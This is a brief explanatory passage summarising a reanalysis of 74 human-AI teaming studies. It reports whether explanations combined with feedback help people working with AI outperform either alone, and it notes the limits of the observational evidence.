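Whether feedback changes the effect of explanations is unsettled. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that only ten included conditions with feedback, in which participants learned the right answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval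 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This makes sense if people need feedback to learn which explanations go with right answers. If so, most experiments have tested explanations in conditions where they can't help much. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and experiments that give feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for twelve such differences, one at a time, and the result stayed in the same direction. None of the 74 papers varied feedback at random. To find out whether feedback makes explanations useful, researchers would have to give people the same cases and the same AI, and randomly assign both the explanations and the feedback.
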